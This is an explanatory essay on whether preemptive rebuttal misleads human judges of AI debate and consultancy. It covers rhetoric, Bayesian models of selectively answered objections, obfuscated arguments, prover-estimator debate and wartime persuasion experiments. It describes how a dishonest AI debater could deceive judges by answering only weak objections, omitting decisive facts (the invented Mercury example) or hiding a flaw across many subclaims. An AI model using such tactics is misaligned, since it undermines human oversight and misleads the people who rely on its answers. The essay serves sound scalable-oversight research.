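# Preemptive rebuttal and whether it misleads human judges of AI argument

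## What preemptive rebuttal is, and who has to judge it

Preemptive rebuttal means stating an objection to one's own case and answering it before an opponent or the audience raises it. A landlord does it by admitting in an advertisement that the flat faces a main road and adding that the windows are triple-glazed. A scientist does it by raising the obvious alternative explanation for a result and arguing against it. The practice is old and often honest. It matters for AI safety because people increasingly have to decide whether to believe arguments that AI systems write on subjects those people cannot check, and whoever chooses which objections to answer has some influence over which ones the reader considers. Whether this misleads human judges in practice is an empirical question, and apparently no one has yet run an experiment that isolates the effect of preemptive rebuttal on human judges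 of AI debates.

### The rhetorical tradition

Greek teachers of rhetoric called preemptive rebuttal *procatalepsis* or *prolepsis*, roughly "anticipation". The definition has hardly changed since. The *procatalepsis* entry in BYU's glossary of rhetorical terms defines it as "refuting anticipated objections". *Prolepsis* can be confusing because it has acquired other meanings over the centuries. In a chapter on anticipating objections, the philosopher Douglas Walton lists six meanings, including a figure of speech that treats a future event as already real ("you're a dead man") and an Epicurean term for preconceptions (Walton (2009), in *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century*).

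Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BCE, treats answering opposing arguments mostly as a matter of order. A speaker who goes first should normally present his own arguments and then rebut the other side's in advance. If the other side has many different arguments, he should start with those, as the orator Callistratus did before the Messenian assembly. A speaker who goes later should attack the previous speech at once, because an audience that liked it won't be receptive to anything else. Aristotle says to attack either the whole speech or "the most important, successful, or vulnerable points in it". The important points and the vulnerable ones may be different, and his example is a character in a play who attacks the silliest argument first. Another Greek handbook of the period claims that anticipation works because even forceful arguments carry much less weight with listeners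 who have already heard them.

The Roman teacher Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), thought anticipating objections was extraordinarily valuable in court, especially in the opening of a speech. But he noted that some advocates who speak first invent objections for the pleasure of answering them. Their opponents can then mock them by thanking them for the warning or denying that they would ever have said anything so idiotic. Quintilian thought the best reply was that nobody answers an objection that nobody has made unless he knows it to be sound. He allowed an exception for objections the other side cannot avoid making. For example, a man found with stolen goods in his house must claim that someone left them there without his knowledge, deposited them with him or gave them to him, so a prosecutor may fairly answer all three claims early.

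This is practitioners' advice, and no one measured its effects. It is still useful because it shows that all of Quintilian's remedies depend on an opponent who speaks next.

In modern argumentation theory, an ordinary exchange takes three moves, in which one party argues, the other objects and the first replies. Walton points out that preemptive rebuttal combines all three in a single move by one party. The speaker therefore writes the objection, despite having the most to lose from a good one. *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves As A Form Of Strategic Manoeuvring* (2006), a conference paper on the same practice, describes two advantages for the speaker. Raising objections looks like fair play, because nobody obliges the speaker to do it. The speaker also chooses which objections to raise, and so pushes the discussion toward topics that suit the case.

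### Why people judge answers they cannot check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, rank tasks by how well people can do or judge them. People can do the easiest tasks themselves, and an AI system can learn by copying them. For harder tasks, people cannot do the task but can recognise a good result, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. For still harder tasks, people cannot reliably judge the result even after an explanation, because the behaviour is too complicated or the answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to spot.

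Researchers call the problem on that top rung scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when the human judges have limited skill and time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model toward outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) says that if the people cannot tell true answers from false ones, this process will teach models merely to sound truthful. Such training could reinforce a rhetorical habit that wins approval whether or not the answer is true.

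Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns something he or she had not thought of, because the systems have an incentive to bring it up.

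The hope rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this an empirical matter, and they worried in particular that people would not give up false beliefs they already held. In their design, the systems choose which answers to defend and may choose the same one. Later experimenters mostly assign one right answer and one wrong one, so one debater has to argue for the wrong answer.

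The 2018 proposal also described a system that learns to point out flaws in answers. What researchers now call a critic, a system whose task is to find faults in another system's answer, comes from this idea. A critic may be one side of a debate or may just give the judge a list of faults.

In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for comparison with debate. Their judges had to answer questions about a story they had not read, and the consultant, who had read it, could quote short extracts. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted the consultant would do no better than chance. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adds a milder version, open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer it defends.

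Consultancy resembles how most people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes in passing that a person who asks one model a question and reads its answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. It also notes that judges in experiments have been less accurate in consultancy than in debate. A person using AI this way can ask follow-up questions, but has to think of them first.

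### An invented example

Suppose a judge who remembers little astronomy wants to know which planet reaches the highest surface temperature. An AI consultant has to defend the wrong answer, Mercury, and writes this:

> The answer is Mercury. It orbits closer to the Sun than any other planet, and sunlight there is several times stronger than on Earth. You may object that Mercury is small, but a small planet can still have a hot surface. You may also object that its nights are bitterly cold. They are, but the question asks for the highest temperature, and the day side passes 400 °C. Venus does shine brighter in our sky, but only because its clouds reflect so much sunlight, so less of it reaches the ground. None of these objections changes the fact that the planet closest to the Sun gets hottest.

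Almost every sentence in that passage is true, and the consultant answers the three objections it raises reasonably well. But the consultant leaves out the fact that decides the question, which is that Venus has a dense carbon dioxide atmosphere that traps heat and keeps the ground at about 465 °C, hotter than Mercury at noon. An opponent in a debate could point this out in one sentence. A consultancy has no opponent, so the judge has to think of it unaided, just after reading a passage that seems to have dealt with the doubts.

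### Four variants

The term "preemptive rebuttal" covers several different things, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect a judge the same way.

The most honest form of preemptive rebuttal is a fair answer to the strongest objection. A consultant defending Venus could acknowledge the best point against it, that Mercury is closer to the Sun, and use Venus's atmosphere to explain why that doesn't settle the question. The consultant defending Mercury can't do the same, because no true statement rebuts the argument about Venus's atmosphere.

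The Mercury consultant answered only weak objections. Everything in such an answer can be true, which makes it hard to police. The fault is an omission, and a judge can notice it only by knowing something from another source. An honest system could also leave out the decisive objection because it failed to think of it. Walton looked for a method of anticipating objections and concluded that there seems to be no way to find all those that someone might raise against an argument, or even all the most powerful ones.

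A consultant might instead present the decisive point as a straw man, a distorted version that is easy to beat: "Some people think the clouds of Venus produce heat of their own, but clouds are not furnaces." This could be worse than not mentioning the point, because when somebody later explains how the atmosphere really traps heat, the judge may think that objection has already been answered. This is a guess about psychology, though, and the judge might just as well feel cheated on hearing the real argument.

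A consultant can also make a bare dismissal, which names the right objection but gives no reason against it: "People will bring up the atmosphere of Venus. That argument does not hold up." *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves As A Form Of Strategic Manoeuvring* separates mentioning an objection from doubting it, denying it and refuting it with an argument, and holds that doubt or denial alone does nothing to support the speaker's own position. A careful judge should give a bare dismissal no weight, or treat it as a tip about where to look. Persuasion researchers distinguish refutational two-sided messages, which mention opposing arguments and try to refute them, from nonrefutational ones, which mention them without trying to refute them. On average, the refutational kind persuades better. Bare dismissal falls between the two, because it claims the opposing argument is wrong without giving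 an argument against it.

Sorting a real passage into one of these variants requires knowing the strongest objection. An experimenter who has chosen a question with a known answer can know this, but a judge usually cannot in the cases that matter for oversight.

### What "regardless of truth" means as a test

To show that preemptive rebuttal persuades people regardless of truth, an experimenter has to give it to the correct side in some cases and the wrong side in others, and judges have to move toward the side using it in both kinds of case. Showing that people often believe false answers that come with preemptive rebuttals would prove very little, since they might have believed the same answers without them. Showing that preemptive rebuttal helps a true case isn't enough either, because judges might be responding to good reasons.

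Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran an experiment along these lines, but for other tactics: anchoring, logical fallacies, professional jargon and length. They generated AI debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. For each story they wrote a plain version of the debate, then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to include the tactic, leaving the other side unchanged. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Each human judge read a single debate.

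Their analysis fits one equation:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX

Y is 1 when the judge picks Side A. X is +1 if Side A used the tactic, −1 if Side B did, and 0 if neither did. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, α measures how much judges favour Side A regardless of the tactic, and β measures the shift toward the side that used it. Liu and colleagues express that shift in percentage points by taking half the difference between how often judges pick Side A when A uses the tactic and how often they pick it when B does. Pooled over the four tactics, the shift was 8.6 points.

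This shift differs from judge accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. For example, suppose judges are 70% accurate when neither side uses the tactic, and then the correct side uses it in half the cases and the wrong side uses it in the other half.

| Effect of the tactic | Correct picks when the correct side uses it | Correct picks when the wrong side uses it | Average shift toward the user | Overall accuracy |
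|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps either side equally | 80% | 60% | +10 points | 70% |
| Helps the correct side, backfires on the wrong one | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| Helps only the wrong side | 70% | 50% | +10 points | 60% |

In the top row, preemptive rebuttal strongly helps true and false answers alike, and overall accuracy does not change. Unchanged accuracy does not show that the tactic is harmless, because it depends on both sides using the tactic equally often. If systems defending false answers use it more than systems defending true ones, accuracy drops toward the 60% in that row.

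The top and bottom rows have the same average shift, but in the bottom row the tactic does not help the correct side. A single pooled β cannot distinguish these two patterns, so a test of preemptive rebuttal should estimate the effect separately for the correct and wrong sides.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) stresses recording what judges believe before the debate begins, since a judge who already knew the answer will otherwise look like one the debate persuaded. Liu and colleagues instead compared people who read the altered debates with others who read the plain ones. Either approach could work here. The plain version should be about as long as the version with the rebuttals, because extra length may sway judges by itself.

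The Liu design leaves the opponent's words unchanged, which isolates the tactic but also means the opponent never reacts to it. This feature would be harder to carry over to a test of preemptive rebuttal, because it would rule out the reply Quintilian thought strongest. The experiment would need a second version in which the opponent has read the rebuttals and may tell the judge what they left out.

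## When answered objections are evidence of truth

An answered objection is evidence for a claim only if the answer would have been harder to find had the claim been false. An advocate who chooses which objections to answer can choose ones that would have been just as easy to answer if the claim were false. We can use Bayes' rule to measure how much this choice matters. The odds on a claim after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

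### Three answered objections

Suppose there are ten possible objections to a claim, and a judge gives the claim a probability of 0.5 before hearing the case. If the claim is true, each objection has a good answer with probability 0.9, since some facts count against even true claims. If the claim is false, that probability is 0.5. The objections are independent, and the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. The advocate raises three objections and answers all three well.

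A judge who treats the three answered objections as a random draw multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for each answer. Three answers multiply the odds by 1.8³, or about 5.8, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.85.

An advocate's good answers to three of ten objections would be stronger evidence for a claim if the objections had been chosen at random. But the advocate chose objections that have good answers, so the judge learns only that at least three of the ten have one. This is almost certain for a true claim, and it also holds for about 95% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.06, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.51.

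A more suspicious judge might ask why the advocate stopped at three. If advocates always answer every objection they can, then the other seven have no good answer. That happens to about 12% of false claims and roughly one true claim in 114,000, so the probability that the claim is true drops below one in ten thousand. The same three answers can therefore justify a probability of 0.85, 0.51 or nearly zero, and the judge can't tell from their wording which is right. The right figure depends on how the advocate picked the answers and whether the advocate ran out of answers or space.

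### Longer lists and hostile choosers

Asking the advocate for more answers helps. Here the advocate still chooses, but has to reach a fixed number.

| Good answers required, out of ten | True claims that can supply them | False claims that can supply them | Probability after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 62% | 0.62 |
| 7 | 99% | 17% | 0.85 |
| 9 | 74% | 1% | 0.99 |
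| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 0.997 |

If the advocate chooses which objections to answer, it must answer seven to justify the 0.85 probability that the trusting judge assigned after three. With nine answered, the likelihood ratio is about 69, so answering almost every objection is strong evidence that the claim is true.

Answering nine objections is strong evidence that a claim is true only if the judge knows that only ten objections are possible. If thirty were possible, over 99% of false claims would have good answers to at least nine of them, and seeing nine chosen answers would leave the judge's probability that the claim is true at 0.50. A judge who knows little about the subject can't tell whether there are ten possible objections or thirty, and nine answers look thorough in either case.

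An opponent who knows which objections have no good answer can solve this problem by always raising one of those if it exists. The claim then survives only if all ten objections have good answers, so the probability that it is true rises to 0.997 after a single exchange. The judge has only one answer to grade and doesn't need to know the list. This result depends on the opponent's knowledge. If the opponent picks an objection at random and the advocate answers it, the probability rises only to 0.64.

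The test is also harsh. A true claim fails it 65% of the time, because one awkward fact is enough. So a judge who sees the claim fail should lower its probability only to about 0.39, and a judge who treats every unanswered objection as a disproof will reject a lot of true claims. (The model makes all ten objections equally telling. Real objections vary, and the atmosphere of Venus is enough on its own to sink the case for Mercury.)

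### When the judge cannot grade the answers

So far we have assumed that the judge can recognise a bad answer, which is generous if the AI system knows much more than the judge. Suppose the expert opponent again raises an unanswerable objection whenever there is one, and the advocate bluffs. If the judge accepts one bluff in ten, the probability that a surviving claim is true falls from 0.997 to 0.80. If the judge accepts half of them, it falls to 0.57. If the judge accepts every fluent answer, the probability stays at 0.5, no matter how many objections the advocate answers or who picks them.

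A small rate of error by the judge does so much damage because false claims almost always need a bluff and true claims need one less often. After a few accepted bluffs, most of the false claims that survive do so because of the judge's mistakes. Training can make this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a system trained to win a judge's approval would end up bluffing where the judge is worst at spotting bluffs.

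The objections' independence also matters. If all ten depend on the same fact, so that either all have good answers or none do, then ten answers are no stronger evidence than one, and the judge should stop at 0.64. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists the lack of a good way to aggregate correlated evidence as one reason existing oversight protocols, including debate, may not work.

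### Disclosure by interested parties

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which interested parties can withhold facts but can't fake them. Under the right conditions, a judge can infer what they are withholding. If everyone knows there are ten objections, an advocate with ten good answers gives all ten, so a judge who sees nine infers that the advocate has no good answer to the tenth. An advocate with nine therefore gives all nine, because giving eight would look like having only eight. The same reasoning applies to each smaller number, so the judge takes any unanswered objection as one the advocate can't answer, as the suspicious judge did above.

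This is called unravelling. *Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) describes it as a prediction that strategic forces lead firms to disclose information voluntarily. The prediction depends on the audience drawing the right conclusion from silence. Whether people do so is an empirical question, which mock-trial experiments on one-sided evidence also address.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A decision maker who thinks strategically and knows a good deal about the facts at issue and each party's aims may not need competition. For a decision maker without these advantages, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and sophistication.

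The judge who remembers little astronomy may know that the consultant wants to win, but that doesn't help much if the judge doesn't know to ask about atmospheres. General suspicion might make the judge less confident in Mercury, but it won't lead the judge to Venus. An opponent would point out Venus, and the two sides' interests are directly opposed, since one wins the debate only if the other loses.

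However, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) found that when several senders each choose what information to communicate, the effect of competition on how much they reveal is ambiguous in general. The paper identifies a condition on the information available to each sender that guarantees they reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. For debate, this is a reason to consider what each system can show the judge, as well as whether the two systems are rivals.

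All of these results concern idealised decision makers. They describe what a judge would need to resist selective rebuttal but don't measure how people respond to it.

### The duty to answer objections

Under the rules of pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory concerned with reasonable discussion, a party who advances a view must defend it if the other party asks. According to O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, this includes being willing to defend the view against objections, and a responsible advocate confronts opposing arguments instead of avoiding them. Mentioning an objection without answering it does not meet this duty.

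The duty to answer objections strictly covers only those the other party has raised. *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves As A Form Of Strategic Manoeuvring* adds that an arguer who voluntarily raises an objection must answer that one too. The opponent normally chooses which objections the advocate has to answer, as in the arrangement that gave 0.997, but in preemptive rebuttal the advocate chooses them. The consultant defending Mercury answers every objection it raises, yet would still fail on an informed opponent's first question.

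O'Keefe concludes that the fair way to handle objections is broadly the persuasive one too, since refuting them tends to persuade better than ignoring them. But dishonest speakers then have as much reason to answer objections as honest ones, so the mere presence of rebuttals does little to help a judge tell them apart.

### Why debate should favour true answers

The ten-objection example shows why lying might be harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and colleagues hope. An advocate for a false claim needs a good answer to every objection, but on average five of the ten have none. The opponent needs to raise only one of those.

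An argument can be far too long for a judge to read, so debaters can break it into smaller claims and pursue only the disputed one, a method called recursion. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the author traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The human judge can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

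In theory, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. The result depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They wanted judges who were careful but did not know the subject, so they kept only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them.

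In a trick that closely resembles the Mercury passage, a dishonest debater could make only correct claims that together gave a misleading impression. An honest opponent who had to dispute one claim at a time had no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything said in that round, so that the opponent could attack the overall impression.

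They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of those claims must be false, but the opponent can't say which without finding a factor, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

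The dishonest debater's general method is to pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and then defend the subclaim in the same way. Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater takes a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater can split each of them again so that exactly one of the resulting four claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

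In the ten-objection example, the opponent was useful because it could identify the weak point. When an argument is obfuscated, the opponent can tell that a weak point exists but not where it is, so it has to choose what to attack at random.

The judge can't just distrust long arguments either, because honest ones also get long. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments for physics answers, and each ran to around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The dishonest debater can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater can't show otherwise without going through every step. Barnes and Christiano could not find a way to tell honest long arguments from flawed ones by looking at the exchange. They granted that the arithmetic example is too easy, because an honest debater might persuade a judge that an argument is suspicious if it relies on something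 as hard as finding factors. Their physics examples gave the judge no similar reason for suspicion.

Obfuscation is a different trick from preemptive rebuttal, but the two could work well together. An advocate could answer three easy objections while structuring the argument so that no one can find the false claim it depends on.

### Making the prover find the mistake

One reply requires the advocate to write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more, but the debaters have to supply the full argument in a form people can judge. In the software example, the author would have to document every part of the program so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism.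 This is the last row of the table above, preemptive rebuttal with nothing left out, and it gives up the efficiency that recursion was supposed to provide.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, keeps the recursion and changes who has to locate the mistake. It goes like this:

1. The prover gives an answer. The estimator gives a probability that the claim at issue is true, and the prover earns a small initial reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with it.
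2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims and says whether the estimator's probability for the main claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together. It can say, for instance, that exactly one of the four is false.
4. The protocol compares what those probabilities imply for the main claim with what the estimator said before. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it predicted and loses if they differ the other way. The estimator's reward is the reverse.
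5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with larger rewards at each level.
6. At the bottom, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's next set of probabilities.

Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover picks one and claims that 75% is too low. If the human judge checks that subclaim, the prover gains 0.25 if it is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator only has to give probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about where the flaw is, whereas the opponent in the older protocol had to find the flaw.

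The main theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels and ρ a measure of how delicate the argument is. An honest prover who can answer all of its own subclaims expects a reward of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

and for any prover there is an estimator, using not much more computation than the prover, that holds the prover's average reward to at most

P(the prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A prover who lies half the time therefore gets little more than half of what honesty would guarantee. The estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step has to be small.

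The weak point is ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A ten-step proof is more fragile because an error in any step ruins it, so ρ is 10.

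Delicate arguments are a problem because a dishonest estimator can attack a correct argument with the same reply an honest estimator uses to defend itself. A dishonest estimator can respond to a correct ten-step proof by saying that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be wrong. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on any step, and the honest prover is rewarded only for those ten points. With five levels of ten subclaims, training might need on the order of 100,000 debates to produce a useful signal, or nearer 1,000 if ρ is 4. When no stable argument is available, the protocol tends to reject the claim, much as the harsh opponent rejected 65% of true claims.

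The definition of stability has also needed correction. An error in the first version of the paper affected the main theorem, and three researchers who found and fixed it joined the July 2026 revision as co-authors.

Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language account of the protocol, wrote that it does not handle her original examples, because the difficulty was always to tell honest but delicate arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting both is safe but loses the honest ones. She has a point, although a protocol that rewards obfuscation is surely worse than one that is sometimes useless. How much is lost by rejecting both depends on how often true answers have sturdy arguments, which nobody knows. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved, for the first version, that such arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth.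 They then ask whether a human judge with three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent, and a judge who has just read three answered objections would have to work out the same thing about the answers.

Irving added in the same discussion that the estimator must also have roughly the same knowledge as the prover. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

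### A first attempt at training

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. Nobody can run the procedure in the proof because it needs the true answers at every step. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried ordinary reinforcement learning instead.

The researchers used questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The prover and estimator started as copies of a language model with one billion parameters, and larger models stood in for the human judge at the end of each debate. They trained the estimator after every batch to make its probabilities match the judge's verdicts, and the prover every fifth batch to earn reward.

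The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that models do not automatically learn to follow incentives that work in theory, though they say this does not refute the theory. They also attribute the failures to structure rather than scale, which is hard to accept given the limitations they list: small models, short debates, noisy verdicts and no measure of obfuscation. A prover can't hide a flaw in a relevant subclaim if it can't write one. The experiment shows that getting the protocol to work takes more than specifying the rewards, but it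 doesn't show whether capable models would learn to be honest under it.

### Errors that human judges share

Every protocol so far assumes that a person will answer the last question correctly often enough. Buhl and colleagues list this in their safety case as a separate assumption from the absence of obfuscated arguments. Asking several people or several related questions averages out random mistakes. It doesn't remove systematic mistakes, which most people make in the same direction, and a system that benefits from those mistakes has an incentive to steer debates toward them.

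Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people always rated cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it could word them to get favorable ratings. An estimator that predicted the human ratings would contradict itself, and one that gave accurate estimates would lose at the final step. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. If people are systematically biased, even checking every branch of the argument could give the wrong answer, so a protocol that only speeds up that check can't be relied on either. He suggested looking for protocols that tolerate some kinds of systematic error.

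One such idea gives the opposing system a limited right to overrule the human. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that no one knows which. Before the debate, the opponent fixes a rule that picks out at most a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, the opponent can replace the human's answer with any other. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the advocate wins only if its argument survives any set of errors of that size.

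It is unclear what "all questions" should include. People may be right about 99% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into the remaining 1%. Measuring ε on the questions that debaters actually reach would fix this, but it is much harder to defend the assumption that people rarely err on those questions. The right to overrule could also be too strong. For a narrow subject, a share ε of all questions might include every question that matters, and the opponent could then block a true answer by rewriting all the relevant evidence.

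This remedy would not suit preemptive rebuttal well. If people systematically give too much credit to a speaker who has answered some objections, the error could arise in almost every debate, not just on a rare set of questions, because an advocate can raise and answer objections on any subject.

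## Experiments on messages that raise and refute opposing arguments

Since the Second World War, psychologists have tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they address objections. Their experiments compare a one-sided message, which gives only supporting arguments, with a two-sided message, which also raises opposing ones. On average, refuting objections makes a message slightly more persuasive. Almost all of these experiments measured only whether people agreed with the message, and very few could check whether people were right to agree.

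### The Army's radio programmes

In early 1945, the US Army worried that its soldiers expected the war to end soon. War Department researchers Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield used this problem to compare two ways of arguing. Schramm (1960) reprinted their 1949 account in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

The Armed Forces Radio Service made two programmes for the experiment. In both, a commentator concluded that beating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided programme lasted fifteen minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large army that the Americans had not yet faced and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided programme contained all of this plus four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. The commentator mentioned these advantages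 where they were relevant, but he did not present the strongest possible case for a short war.

Soldiers in eight training companies filled in an opinion survey in the first week of April. A week later, one platoon from each company heard the one-sided programme, another heard the two-sided one and a third heard neither. The soldiers then answered some of the same questions in what looked like an unrelated feedback form. The researchers matched the anonymous forms using details such as date of birth, which left 625 men: 214 for each programme and 197 in the control group.

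In the main question, the researchers asked each man for his best guess at how long the war with Japan would last. They counted a shift of half a year or more as a change. They subtracted the share of men who moved to a shorter estimate from the share who moved to a longer one, and then subtracted the same difference for the control group.

| Soldiers | Net move to a longer estimate, one-sided programme | Net move to a longer estimate, two-sided programme |
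|---|---|---|
| Expected less than two years of war | 36% | 48% |
| Expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

Over the whole group, the two programmes did about equally well. Hovland and colleagues concluded that two-sided arguments work better on educated people and on people who initially disagree, and that one-sided arguments work better on less educated people who already agree. But the evidence for one-sided arguments comes from a single group, probably a few dozen men, who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. Their net move was 64% for the one-sided programme and −3% for the two-sided one. The researchers calculated that this large reversal was unlikely to be due to chance. In the other three combinations of schooling and initial opinion, the two-sided programme did better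 by 7 to 15 points.

The commentator's forecast was also badly wrong. Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after Germany. The two-sided programme therefore persuaded many soldiers of something false, but the one-sided programme persuaded about as many, and nobody knew at the time that the forecast was wrong.

### The objection that both programmes left out

Neither programme discussed whether the Soviet Union would join the war against Japan, because the Army could not take a position on it. The omission became a problem when the Soviets announced, less than a week before the broadcasts, that they would not renew their non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked on the form what the programme had left out, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided version mentioned Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided version.

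Among soldiers who expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Soviet help, 28% said the two-sided programme had taken all the important facts into account, while 46% said so of the one-sided programme. Among those who expected a short war without much Soviet help, the figures were almost equal, at 46% and 44%.

Hovland and colleagues inferred that an argument that seems to cover both sides can "boomerang" if it omits an important objection that listeners know. The data on opinions support this less well than the data on completeness do. The two-sided programme changed more minds than the one-sided one even among the men counting on Soviet help, by 7 points. It led by 16 points among the others, but with only 66 to 86 men in each group, the difference between those leads could easily be due to chance.

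The complaints came mainly from men who already had the missing argument in mind. This matters for judges of AI arguments, who may not have it in mind, as in the Mercury example. According to Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky found a related pattern in 1955. Leaving out well-known opposing facts weakened an argument, but so did including opposing facts that the audience had not heard before. A speaker who only wants to persuade therefore has reason to raise familiar objections and omit unfamiliar ones. The decisive objection will often be unfamiliar to a layperson judging an expert system's argument.

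### Mentioning an objection and refuting it

The wartime commentator mostly outweighed the opposing arguments instead of rebutting them one by one. Later researchers tested refutational and nonrefutational messages separately. In a vaccine experiment, for example, a one-sided message might describe only the benefits, a nonrefutational message would add the risks, and a refutational message would also explain why the risks should not put people off. Okuno, Arai and colleagues (2022) used a typical modern design in *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines*. They randomly assigned people in Japan to one of these three types of message about vaccines and gave them two questionnaires.

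Many experiments use a single text for each version, so a difference between versions might come from a quirk of the wording. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, reduced this problem by using 17 messages. Versions that raised and refuted opposing arguments persuaded best, one-sided versions came next, and versions that raised opposing arguments without refuting them came last. This order was consistent across the messages. Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, found the same order in the combined results of earlier experiments.

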